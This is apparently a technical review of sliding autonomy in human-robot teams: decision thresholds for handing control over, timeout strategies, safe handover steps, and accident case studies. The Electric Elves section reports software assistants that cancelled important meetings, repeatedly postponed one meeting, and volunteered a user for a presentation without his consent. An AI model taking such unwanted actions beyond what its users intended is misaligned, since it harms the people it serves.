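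A robot that acts on its own initiative also has to make its reasons visible. In another experiment by Bruemmer and colleagues, 64 people explored a maze with a robot in safe mode. Half had live video and half had a three-dimensional map built from the robot's sensor readings. The two groups explored about the same amount of the maze, but people with the map tried less often to drive in a direction the robot had blocked, 11.0 times on average compared with 14.3. The map showed the information the robot used to decide when to stop, so people could see what was in the way. The video could already show the next room while the robot was still stuck at the door frame.

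In an earlier version of shared mode, the robot automatically started a behavior for getting itself unstuck. Some users found this confusing and fought the robot for control. The developers kept the behavior but made the robot ask permission before starting it. This change would probably be useful in other systems, because the robot can still detect a problem but the person present decides whether it should act. It would not help if the person had stopped responding.

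### When there are several people

In the team experiment, drivers sometimes refused to turn when their teammates told them to, saying it was better to let the robot choose the path. At other times they overrode the robot. When a team includes several people, the designer has to specify which of them may start a change of control and whose instruction counts when two of them disagree.

Dias, Kannan and colleagues (2008), in *Sliding Autonomy for Peer-To-Peer Human-Robot Teams*, consider teams in which several people and several robots work together as peers. They identify six capabilities that such a team needs:

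- requesting help;
- maintaining coordination;
- establishing situation awareness;
- interacting at different levels of granularity, so that help can range from a small correction to a whole task;
- prioritizing team members;
- learning from interactions.

The assembly team already needed most of these with one person and three robots. Prioritizing team members is the main addition. Suppose a second supervisor joined the assembly team and the arm asked for help. Without an order of priority, both supervisors might reach for the joystick, or each might leave the request to the other.

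Dias and colleagues used a treasure hunt by a team of people and robots to show that several of these capabilities are important. The list is useful for checking a design, but it doesn't specify who should have the initiative. A team of peers could have all six capabilities and still need a rule about whether a robot may take control from a person.

### A rule for choosing

A designer can best start with how well the robot detects its own failures, because this determines how far anyone can rely on its requests. The designer can measure this by running trials and counting how many of its failures the robot reports, and then consider how much time the person has to watch.

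| Does the robot detect most of its failures? | Does the person have time to watch? | Who should be able to start a change |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The person, at any time. The robot should also ask when it does detect a problem. |
| No | No | No choice will be enough. The robot needs better failure detection, or the person needs fewer robots. |
| Yes | No | Mainly the robot, by asking for help. The person should still be able to step in. |
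| Yes | Yes | Either. With one robot and an easy way to switch, human-initiative control may do just as well. |

The table's entry for a busy person differs from the rule in the assembly experiment, where the person could step in only when the robots asked. Sellner and colleagues set this rule to imitate someone who isn't watching. In a real system, a supervisor who happens to notice a beam slipping should be able to stop the arm, especially if they will be held responsible for the damage.

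The details of the arrangement then depend on how skilled the person and the robot are. If the person is much better than the robot at many subtasks, the robot will have reason to ask for help constantly, so the person needs a way to postpone or refuse requests. If the person is a beginner and the robot drives well, the robot should lead and the person should be able to redirect it. If neither is very skilled, handing over control won't achieve much, and the robot may do better to stop and wait for someone else.

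Letting the robot take control without asking needs a separate justification. The case is strongest when the person can't respond, or is about to cause harm that the robot can reliably detect, such as tipping a rover over. Slow progress is weak evidence of either condition. EMICS could have trouble distinguishing an operator who had driven over to read a hazard sign from one who had stopped paying attention.

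## Calculating when control should move

A robot that is allowed to start a change of control still needs a way to decide when to do so. EMICS relied on slow progress as its signal, but slow progress can have several causes. A better rule would take into account how likely each cause is and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### A threshold for acting

Horvitz derived such a rule for LookOut, an email assistant that offered to make calendar appointments. The rule requires one probability and four judgments of value. Let *G* be the condition under which acting is right, and let *p* be the probability of *G* given the evidence. For LookOut, *G* was that the user wanted an appointment. For a robot that may take control, *G* could be that the operator has stopped paying attention.

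The robot can act (*A*) or not act (*¬A*), and *G* can be true or false (*¬G*). The designer gives each of the four outcomes a utility, *u*, between 0 and 1. The values here are invented:

| | Operator has stopped paying attention | Operator is paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes control | *u(A, G)* = 1.0 | *u(A, ¬G)* = 0.6 |
| Robot waits | *u(¬A, G)* = 0.4 | *u(¬A, ¬G)* = 1.0 |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

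*EU(act) = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)*

*EU(wait) = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)*

Let *b* be the benefit of acting when *G* is true, which is *u(A, G) − u(¬A, G)*. Let *c* be the cost of acting when *G* is false, which is *u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)*. Acting is better than waiting when *p × b* is greater than *(1 − p) × c*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p > c / (b + c)*

In the example, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, so the robot should take control if it is more than 40% sure that the operator has stopped paying attention.

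The utilities can change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help then does more harm. If the operator might be squeezing the robot through a doorway, for example, the designer could cut the utility of wrongly taking control from 0.6 to 0.1, which would raise the threshold to 60%. EMICS's exception for a reversing robot was a crude adjustment of this kind.

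The robot could also ask whether the operator is still driving. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking also helps less than immediately doing the right thing. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 whether or not the operator is paying attention. The robot should then wait if *p* is below about 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 75%, and take control if it is higher. The threshold for taking control rises from 40% to 75% only because the robot can now ask.

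Horvitz taught LookOut to estimate *p* from the wording of an email using about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. A robot would need similar examples, such as recordings of driving in which someone has noted when the operator was distracted.

LookOut's users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is probably more practical for a robot team. Few supervisors could say whether an interruption has a utility of 0.6 or 0.7, but more might be able to say how sure a robot should be before it takes control.

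The formula has no term for the time spent waiting for an answer. LookOut did withdraw a question the user ignored, after a delay that depended on *p*. But ignoring a question about an appointment rarely delays anyone else, whereas a supervisor who ignores one robot's question may be holding up two others.

### Comparing expected completion times

The assembly team's rule is based entirely on time. When a task starts, and again after each failure, the software compares how long the task should take if the robot makes the next attempt with how long it should take if the person does. Sellner and colleagues chose this method because they thought that no fixed rule, such as trying twice and then asking for help, would suit every case.

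Let *i* be the number of times the robot has already failed at the task, and *j* the number of times the person has. In slightly simplified notation, the calculation is:

*T(i, j) = the smaller of T_r(i, j) and T_h(i, j)*

*T_r(i, j) = s × t_s + (1 − s) × [t_f + T(i + 1, j)]*

*T* is the expected time to finish the task, *T_r* is that time if the robot makes the next attempt, and *T_h* is that time if the person does. The robot succeeds with probability *s*, taking an average time of *t_s* when it succeeds and *t_f* when it fails. The software takes all three figures from past attempts that followed the same number of failures, because one failure was a good predictor of another. The formula for *T_h* is the same as for *T_r* but uses the person's records.

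*T* appears again on the right because a failure leads to the same decision, now with one more failure on record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that docking a beam takes the robot 60 seconds if it succeeds and 90 seconds if it fails, and that a person always succeeds in 120 seconds. The robot's success rate is 75% on its first attempt but only 40% after a failure. If the robot tries first and the person takes over after a failure, the average time is:

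*0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (90 + 120) = 97.5 seconds*

This is less than 120 seconds, so the robot should try. If it fails, the average time from then on with a second robot attempt is:

*0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × (90 + 120) = 150 seconds*

The robot should now ask the person, who would need only 120 seconds. With these times, the robot should try whenever its chance of success is above 60%.

The software keeps separate records for each person. Because beginners are still getting faster, it fits a logarithmic learning curve to their times and uses the next point on the curve as its prediction. In the group's data, the logarithmic curve predicted later performance better than a straight line or an exponential or quadratic curve. People's times generally leveled off after 15 to 20 attempts at a task, at which point the software switches to using the person's average time.

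Besides not letting a person hand a task back, the method has two flaws that Sellner and colleagues acknowledge. One is that switching control biases the records. The software counts giving up control as a failure and immediately starts timing the other party, no matter how much of the task is left. Suppose the robot gets a beam almost all the way in before giving up, and the person finishes in 10 seconds. The records now show the person docking a beam in 10 seconds, so the software will be too likely to ask them next time. The group suggested keeping separate averages according to how often both parties had already failed.

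The other flaw is that the software ignores the person's queue and may ask one person for help with several tasks at once. Suppose the person in the docking example needs another 60 seconds to finish helping a different robot. Asking for help would then take 180 seconds. The robot should try again, even with a 40% chance of success. This would take 150 seconds on average, and the person would be free before a failed attempt ended. Adding the expected wait to *T_h* would correct this flaw, although the person would still have to choose which of several robots to help first.

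The rule also treats all failures of the same length as equally bad, even if one sends a connector rolling across the floor. The group considered including labor, repairs and other costs, but their software compared only times.

### Asking with a time limit

The assembly software limits how long a person can spend on a task, but it bases the limit on the person's usual pace and doesn't account for how much a delay harms the rest of the team. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows how to base the limit on that harm.

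They developed their method in response to problems with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used in 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. At first, each Friday learned from its user's past answers what to do and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

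The developers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes:

- One Friday canceled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from its training examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
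- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

Five minutes was a poor limit on waiting for replies in a group whose members moved around, because users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. If a pending reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment, about 63% of replies from someone at a desk arrive within five minutes, but only 8% from someone with a handheld.

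Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. A simple strategy is to ask, wait for a set time and then act. In a longer one, an agent managing a meeting might ask, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and only then act.

For the simple strategy, let *L* be the time limit. Its expected utility is:

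*EU(L) = ∫ d(t) × [Q_h − W(t)] dt + N(L) × [Q_m − W(L)]*

The integral runs from 0 to *L* and covers replies that arrive within the limit. In it, *d(t)* is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q_h* is the value of the person's decision, and *W(t)* is the total loss from delay up to that time. The rest of the formula covers the case in which no reply arrives in time and the machine acts. *N(L)* is the probability of this case, and *Q_m* is the value of the machine's decision.

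The best limit is the one at which waiting slightly longer would gain as much as it costs. Differentiating the formula and setting the result to zero gives:

*r × (Q_h − Q_m) = w(L)*

Here *r* is the rate at which replies arrive if none has come yet, and *w(L)* is the loss per second of delay at the limit *L*.

Suppose that replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 per second and that the person's decision is worth 4 units more than the machine's. Waiting then gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units per second. If delay loses 0.02*t* units per second at time *t*, the loss is smaller than the gain until 20 seconds, when the two are equal. The machine should therefore ask, wait up to 20 seconds, and act alone if no reply comes. The person has an 86% chance of replying in that time.

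This strategy gains an average of about 2.3 units over acting immediately, compared with 2.0 for waiting indefinitely and 1.4 for giving up after five seconds. In this example, a limit that is much too short is worse than no limit.

If the loss from delay grows at a constant rate, the best choice is either to act immediately or to wait indefinitely. At a constant 0.3 units per second, the machine in the example would always gain more by waiting than it lost. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. It could apply to a robot team that loses only working time, at a steady rate, while it waits.

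The result depends on replies arriving at a constant rate, which is doubtful for a remote supervisor. The radio link may have failed, or the supervisor may have left the room, and both become more likely the longer the silence lasts. The expected reply rate therefore falls as the robot waits, so it should eventually stop waiting even if each second of delay does no more harm than the one before.

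A team can also change its plans to reduce the harm done by waiting, as Friday did by postponing a meeting. A robot arm waiting for help might back away from the connector so that the crane can work elsewhere. Scerri and colleagues show that such a change is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. Someone very likely to reply doesn't need the extra time, and someone very unlikely to reply won't use it. Each change also causes problems of its own, so one long postponement is better than 50 short ones.

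Each Friday used a Markov decision process to choose among longer strategies. This model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and rewards of what follows. A computer can use it to work out the best action for every situation in advance. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations and effectively ruled out postponing the meeting four times or more.

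The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and repeated none of the four types of mistake. Its remaining errors were typically no worse than asking the user a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the method was practical. But the ten users belonged to the developers' research group, and some adapted to the system by arriving a minute or two early so that their Friday wouldn't postpone the meeting.

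The full model isn't always necessary. One of its uses was to decide when to stop accepting offers to give a presentation. Conditions varied little from week to week, so three lines of code that asked the group's leader and then acted after a fixed time would have stopped accepting offers within a few hours of when the full model did. A robot team whose supervisor is always at the same desk might also need only a well-chosen time limit.

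Scerri and colleagues also applied their model to an earlier experiment by Goodrich, Olsen, Crandall and Palmer on remotely operated robots. It reproduced the general pattern that performance fell less for more autonomous robots when their operator neglected them. This is weak support for the model, because Scerri and colleagues already knew the results when they fitted it. The method also treats each decision separately, so it has much the same problem with queues as the assembly software. It doesn't account for the slower replies that are likely when several robots ask one person for help.

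### Allowing for a person who may take over

The discussion so far has assumed that the person only answers requests. Under mixed-initiative control, the machine's best choice also depends on how likely the person is to take over unasked. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this likelihood in a method called Flip-Team.

In Flip-Team, the person and the machine have the same goal, and one of them has control at each step. Control passes between them only when both agree, except that the person can also try to take over without the machine's agreement. This succeeds with probability *p*, the override propensity, which stands for how ready the person is to intervene. The model therefore represents a tired or overly trusting operator as someone whose attempts to take over often fail.

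Let *H* be the cost of switching for the person, such as the effort of turning their attention to the robot. Let *A* be the corresponding cost for the machine, and let *Δ* be the amount that the team would save from then on if the person had control. Trying to take over costs *H* and saves an average of *p × Δ*, so it pays when:

*Δ > H / p*

Suppose that *H* and *A* are both 2 and that *Δ* is 3. Trying to take over is worthwhile if *p* is 0.8, because the takeover threshold is 2.5, but not if *p* is 0.5, because the threshold is then 4. A handover that both parties agree to is certain to succeed, but *H + A* is 4, which is more than the 3 it would save. The machine should therefore keep control when *p* is 0.5, even though the person would do the job better.

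Banik and Hovakimyan also show that trying to take over alone can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *H / (H + A)*, which is 0.5 in the example. Below that, any saving large enough to justify a change also justifies an agreed handover, which is more certain.

Their condition for an agreed handover, that *Δ* exceeds *A / (1 − p)*, seems to be wrong when *p* is below this minimum. If *p* is 0.2 in the example, the threshold is 2.5, so the team would incur a cost of 4 to save 3. An engineer who uses the method should compare the costs directly.

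In a full task, *Δ* changes from moment to moment. The method works backward from the end, calculating the future cost under each party at every step. For systems with simple linear physics and costs of a certain form, engineers can do this in advance with exact formulas.

Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that designers use the minimum value of *p* as a guide. If an operator's propensity is too low, the system could alert them or make switching easier. If it is consistently high, the operator may be intervening too much. They propose estimating *p* by counting how often the operator takes over when the machine has control and hasn't asked for a change.

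This estimate could be misleading. Someone who supervises a very reliable robot will rarely need to take over, so the count would make them look inattentive even if they would intervene immediately in an emergency. A better estimate would count only the occasions when a takeover was needed, but these may be too rare to provide much data.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude. The "person" was a second control program that corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. They set *p* by hand, without calibrating it on people, to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end.

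| Rule for who has control | Average total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Always the simulated person | 43.2 | 0 |
| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0 |
| The simulated person whenever the error is above a set size | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the simulated person's and 11% lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, but these don't match its table. The rule based on error did poorly, which shows the risk of switching control without considering the cost of a switch. EMICS might not do as badly, because the Birmingham group had tuned EMICS's threshold to people's behavior.

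The descent lasted only three seconds, and a real operator would struggle to take control and give it back in that time. The test therefore shows that the mathematics can work but provides little evidence about how people would perform.

*Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) has the same limitation. It presents a model for finding disaster victims, in which the robot decides whether to follow the operator's commands or take control based on how thoroughly it has searched its surroundings, whether it has found a victim, and whether the operator is searching nearby or moving on. For example, it takes control if the operator has stayed in one place too long. In 30 simulated runs, the model significantly helped simulated novice and intermediate operators but made no significant difference to experts. The novices drove in random directions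 and the experts knew where the victims were, so real operators would probably fall between them.

### Estimates in unfamiliar situations

All four methods depend on estimates, which are likely to be least accurate in new situations, where the robot may most need help.

| Method | What it needs to estimate | How a new situation could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | The probability that action is needed, and the value of each outcome | Familiar evidence may have a new meaning. An operator may have stopped the robot to listen for survivors. |
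| Expected completion times | Each party's success rate and speed | The records may come from easier conditions. |
| Asking with a time limit | The reply rate, the value of each party's decision, and the cost of delay | The person may need longer to understand the problem and may decide no better than the machine. |
| Flip-Team | The override propensity, the switching costs, and the future cost under each party | An operator who has never had to take over has left no record of how they would react. |

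More data of the same kind helps only up to a point, because a small error near a threshold usually does little harm. Suppose the docking robot has succeeded in 18 of 24 first attempts, or 75%. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 53% to 90%, so the true rate could be below the 60% needed to justify trying. But even if it is 53%, trying first takes about 130 seconds on average, only 10 more than asking.

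A new situation can cause much larger errors. If dust covers the bar codes, the robot's chance of success might fall to 10%, and trying first would take 195 seconds on average. The estimate from past records would still be 75%, and another hundred records from clean conditions would only make the software more confident in that wrong estimate.

When the assembly software runs out of records, its assumptions also favor whoever is making the attempt. To keep the calculation finite, Sellner and colleagues assumed that an attempt would succeed if it followed more failures than the records covered. They found that this hardly mattered with a reasonably large set of records, because such long runs of failures were unlikely. With few records it could matter a lot, because a robot that has never had to retry a task would plan as though a second attempt were certain to succeed.

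Mirsky and colleagues recommend transfer-of-control strategies for today's software agents, but warn that a model's guarantees may fail when relevant information is missing or a tool has unexpected effects. They would add estimates of whether an action can be undone and whether a person is available. Robots could use both estimates. An action the robot can undo is a much safer choice when the other estimates are doubtful.

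A designer can check how much an error in each estimate would matter by changing the estimate and seeing whether the decision changes. Scerri and colleagues did this for Electric Elves and found that small changes around their chosen values made little difference, but small changes elsewhere in the range sometimes altered the assistant's behavior dramatically. Designers of a robot team should run the same check with the values they expect at a difficult site as well as those they measured in the laboratory.

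The robot can also ask for help when it lacks relevant records. If nobody can answer and stopping is safe, it may be better to stop than to rely on a calculation based on different conditions.

Fixed limits are another protection because they apply no matter how confident the robot is. Users of Electric Elves could forbid particular actions, and some barred their Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. The software then planned the best strategy within those limits. For the assembly team, a similar limit could keep the arm from pushing a beam until the Roving Eye has confirmed that the crane is bracing the connector, even if the calculation favors going ahead.

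## Carrying out the handover safely

A robot that is right to ask for help can still cause an accident if it gives up control before anyone is ready to take it. Designers can guard against this by dividing the handover into eight steps. Each step needs a time limit, because the person may not respond or the radio link may fail.

| Step | Failure it prevents | If time runs out | Sign that the step is missing |
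|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the need | The robot keeps trying something that isn't working. | The robot treats a lack of progress as a failure. | In trials, people notice problems before the robot reports them. |
| Enter a safe state or buy time | The robot reaches the hazard while the person is still reading the screen. | The robot makes the least harmful stop it can. | If nobody answers, the robot keeps moving toward the hazard. |
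| Request help | Nobody knows that the robot needs help. | The robot repeats the request, then calls someone else. | The log shows requests with no named recipient. |
| Show the context | The person fixes the wrong problem. | The robot goes on waiting and offers a replay. | People begin each takeover by moving the camera around. |
| Receive acknowledgement | The robot hands control to an empty chair. | The robot keeps control and stays in its safe state. | Control changes hands even when the operator has left the room. |
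| Transfer control | The robot obeys two sets of commands, or none. | The robot cancels the transfer and stays in its safe state. | The robot lurches, or carries out old commands after the switch. |
| Confirm | Each side believes that the other has control. | The robot stops and shows that nobody has control. | People give the wrong answer when someone asks who has control. |
| Return control | The robot resumes a plan that no longer fits. | The robot asks whether the person has finished. | The robot moves off as soon as the person releases the joystick. |

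The robot enters the safe state before making the request because the wait for an answer is unpredictable. In an override, the person has already seen the problem and can go straight to the transfer, but the last two steps still apply.

Stopping a robot isn't always safe, because a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. In a team, one robot's safe state also depends on what the others are doing. If the assembly team's arm stops with a beam half inserted, the crane has to keep bracing the connector, so switching off every robot would be a mistake.

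Contact can also fail after the transfer. In one experiment in *Prompt2Auto* (2025), a robot arm detected that its remote operator could no longer control it and finished the movement by itself. This makes sense for a movement the robot has learned, but much less sense if the operator took over because the robot couldn't do the job.

Designers probably neglect the return of control more than any other part of a handover. *Physical AI* describes a system that returns control only when the robot's proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second threshold. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising program takes over when a robot's learned control program gets stuck, then moves the robot so that the target is visible and within reach before giving control back. A human operator could also leave the robot somewhere it can start from.

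### How early to ask

Most measurements of how long people take to assume control come from research on cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject, measuring takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis they cite, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically took much longer than the rest, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for them.

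Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. They brake and steer abruptly when they have too little time, but may take the request for a false alarm if it comes far too early. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer, but say the idea needs more research.

A driver can start steering before they understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan and estimate their relative speeds. Placement stopped improving once scenes lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. People therefore need more time to predict where things are going than to know where they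 are.

Remote operators also need time to take control. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), operators needed 3 to 10 seconds after stopping the robot to control it effectively through a force-feedback handle.

Suppose a tractor is driving itself at 2.5 meters per second and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the scene. The tractor travels 50 meters in that time, or 75 meters if the supervisor then needs another 10 seconds to take hold of the controls. If understanding the scene took 40 seconds instead, the tractor would travel 125 meters before the supervisor had control.

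If the tractor's sensors can recognize an obstacle only 30 meters away, the tractor will reach it in 12 seconds, so it can't safely ask for help and keep driving. Slowing to 1 meter per second would give the supervisor 30 seconds, which leaves no margin. If the tractor instead brakes at 1 meter per second squared, it stops in about 3 meters. The supervisor can then take as long as necessary, and the team loses only working time.

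Asking early is better when the tractor can foresee the need, for example at a gate marked on its map. It could ask 125 meters before the gate and still stop if nobody had answered by the time it had to brake. This usually saves time, and safety never depends on a quick answer.

### What to show the person

Sellner and colleagues, who designed the assembly team, ran a separate experiment on how to help a person catch up. Their software kept a recording of the last few seconds, which it could replay when a robot asked for help. They wanted to know what the replay should contain and how long it should be.

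They recruited 32 people and taught them to recognize seven reasons why docking a beam might fail. Each person then watched replays of docking attempts and chose the reason for each request from a list. Between replays they played a video game, to imitate a supervisor with other things to do. There were four displays:

- video from the Roving Eye, the team's camera robot;
- that video and a computer drawing of the positions of the beam and connector;
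- that video and two more, one from a camera on the crane and one from outside the work area;
- all three videos and the drawing.

The replay was a still picture or lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, which made 16 combinations. Each person saw four of these combinations six times each.

People answered fastest with the Roving Eye's video and the drawing, after 5 to 10 seconds of replay. They answered most accurately with the two extra videos and 20 seconds of replay. People were significantly slower but more accurate with the two extra videos than with the Roving Eye's video alone. Adding only the drawing made no significant difference to speed or accuracy.

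People answered sooner after 5 or 10 seconds of video than after a still picture, even though the clock started with the replay and they couldn't answer until it ended. The replay therefore saved more time than it took to watch. The 20-second replay might work better in practice than it did in the experiment, where people had to wait for it to end even if they had already seen the problem.

Sellner and colleagues measured only the time to a diagnosis, and they warn that a wrong diagnosis can waste time later. In a hypothetical case, a fuller display adds 10 seconds to each diagnosis but raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. The fuller display saves time overall if a wrong diagnosis wastes more than about 67 seconds, since 0.15 × 67 is about 10. A wrong diagnosis seems quite likely to waste more than that in a task like docking a beam.

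A short replay with the drawing would be a sensible default, and the supervisor could extend or skip it. The group suspected that experts would gain less from the longer replays, so the default might change as the supervisor gains experience.

### A takeover without understanding

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, concludes in its final report that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and one copilot said "I have the controls".

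The pilots received no clear message that the computers had found conflicting airspeeds. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. Within a minute the aircraft was entering a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot mostly kept raising it.

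The warning later became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the readings that triggered it as invalid. Lowering the nose made those readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose.

At 2:11:37 the other copilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, so the aircraft responded only to the left-hand stick. The first copilot took priority back almost immediately. According to the BEA, neither called out the change. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

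The autopilot gave up control as soon as it detected a problem, and a pilot promptly took over and said so. The handover still failed because the crew had no time to prepare and nothing showed them what was wrong. The iced probes gave wrong speeds for about a minute at most. If the autopilot could have held the aircraft steady for that minute, the crew might have had a much easier problem, though this may not have been possible in turbulence without reliable airspeeds.

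Saying "I have the controls" confirms that someone is holding the controls, but not that they understand the situation. If the robot is already in a safe state, it could have the supervisor choose the problem from a short list, as in the assembly experiment, before it transfers control. This would take a few seconds and would show whether the supervisor had misread the screen.

### Mode confusion and sudden jumps

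Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about who has control, or about what an input does at that moment. It can make a transfer dangerous even when the same person is in charge before and after.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated such a case, the crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. One lever on the pilot's console controlled the fuel valve. The matching lever on the camera operator's console adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

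When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control of the drone to the other console. The lever there now controlled the fuel, and it was in the middle position, which shut off the fuel and stopped the engine. Matching the levers before switching was on a checklist, but this pilot hadn't used it.

The pilot saw the drone losing height and didn't know why. The second console wasn't showing engine data on its main display, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house but injured no one.

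The engineering remedy for the jump is bumpless transfer, which makes the command just after the switch equal to the command just before it. After the accident, engineers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the two consoles' levers disagreed. Software can also start from the old command and fade gradually to the new one:

*u(t) = n(t) + [o(T) − n(T)] × e^(−(t − T)/τ)*

Here *u* is the command the robot follows, *o* is the old controller's command, *n* is the new controller's, *T* is the moment of the switch, and *τ* sets the length of the fade. At the switch, the exponential term is 1, so *u* equals *o* and the robot's command doesn't jump.

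Suppose a robot is driving itself at 0.5 meters per second when a person takes over with the joystick centered. Without a fade, the speed command drops instantly to zero. With an exponential fade whose time constant *τ* is 1 second, the command falls to about 0.18 meters per second after one second and 0.02 after three. The robot rolls on for half a meter in total, so a stop button must bypass the fade.

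A robot that stands still before the transfer avoids most of this, because both speed commands are zero. But an arm pressing on a beam still exerts a force, and the new controller has to start from that force.

The robot's own software can cause a jump when control returns to it. Many control programs add up past errors to correct them. If the program keeps adding while a person is driving, it may make a large, unnecessary correction as soon as it regains control, so the designer should reset the total when control switches. Queued commands cause a similar problem. The robots in *HELP* (2026) receive their commands in batches, so when a person takes over, each robot deletes the rest of its batch and stands by until the operator's signal is synchronized.

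Recent work on interfaces has concentrated on making control visible. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, shows the supervisor the robot's planned path and the status of its tasks. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) proposes headsets that would show people, over their view of the workspace, who controls each robot or task, which approvals are pending and how to intervene. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the displays. Even without headsets, a colored light on each robot could show whether a person, the robot or nobody has control.

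### People who mostly watch

The more reliable a robot is, the less practice its supervisor gets at controlling it, and the harder it is to pay attention. The Air France copilots had no in-flight training at high altitude in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeeds. The BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand. Supervisors of a robot team could similarly practice by driving each robot manually at quiet times and responding to occasional staged requests for help. If they are much slower in the staged takeovers than they were at the end of training, they need more practice.

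Another idea is to let supervisors feel what the machine is doing. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked ten people to judge which of three moving targets someone else was following with a cursor. They were right 88.3% of the time with a hand resting on a handle that moved with the other person's, 84.7% when they could only see the handle move, and 86.6% when it stayed still. Only the difference between feeling and seeing the movement was significant, so there is little evidence that feeling the handle move was better than having it stay still. This method would also be hard to use with several robots at once.

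Some researchers are trying to measure attention directly. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) recorded brain activity and eye movements in 37 drivers who saw a countdown and had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* suggests counting how often the eyes settle on something new. Grubert and colleagues are rightly cautious about such signals, and treat gaze and head position as uncertain evidence that a robot should combine with the context and with what the person explicitly tells it.

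These measures are probably better at showing that someone isn't ready than that they are. A supervisor facing away from the screen can't know what is on it, but someone looking straight at it may still misunderstand it. A robot could therefore use a head tracker to delay a transfer, but not as a substitute for an acknowledgement.

### Struggles over control

A fault in the assembly software could leave a person stuck with a task. In the earlier docking example, the software gives the person the task after the robot's first failure. If the person hands it back, the software compares the times again, gets the same result and immediately returns the task to them. Sellner and colleagues expected that the person would usually have to hand the task back many times before the software's decision changed.

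Operators rarely gave up a task voluntarily, so the software regained control mainly by re-evaluating who should have the task when the person's time limit ran out. For the same reason, a designer might run many trials without seeing the hand-back fault.

The group considered letting the operator either force the robot to make the next attempt or declare themselves unwilling to do the task. The second option seems better, because if the operator forced only one attempt, the software could send another request after the next failure. The robot would still need a fallback if it couldn't do the task, such as another person or a safe state.

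EMICS, which switched control when a robot made slow progress, had the opposite problem of repeatedly taking control from people who wanted to keep it. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) extends it into HierEMICS, which also takes into account whether the operator is paying attention and what they seem to be trying to do.

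One program uses a webcam to estimate the angle of the operator's head and judge whether they are looking at the screen. Another uses the robot's direction and its distance from each known destination to estimate where the operator is heading. If that seems to be a place of interest, the software treats the operator as exploring.
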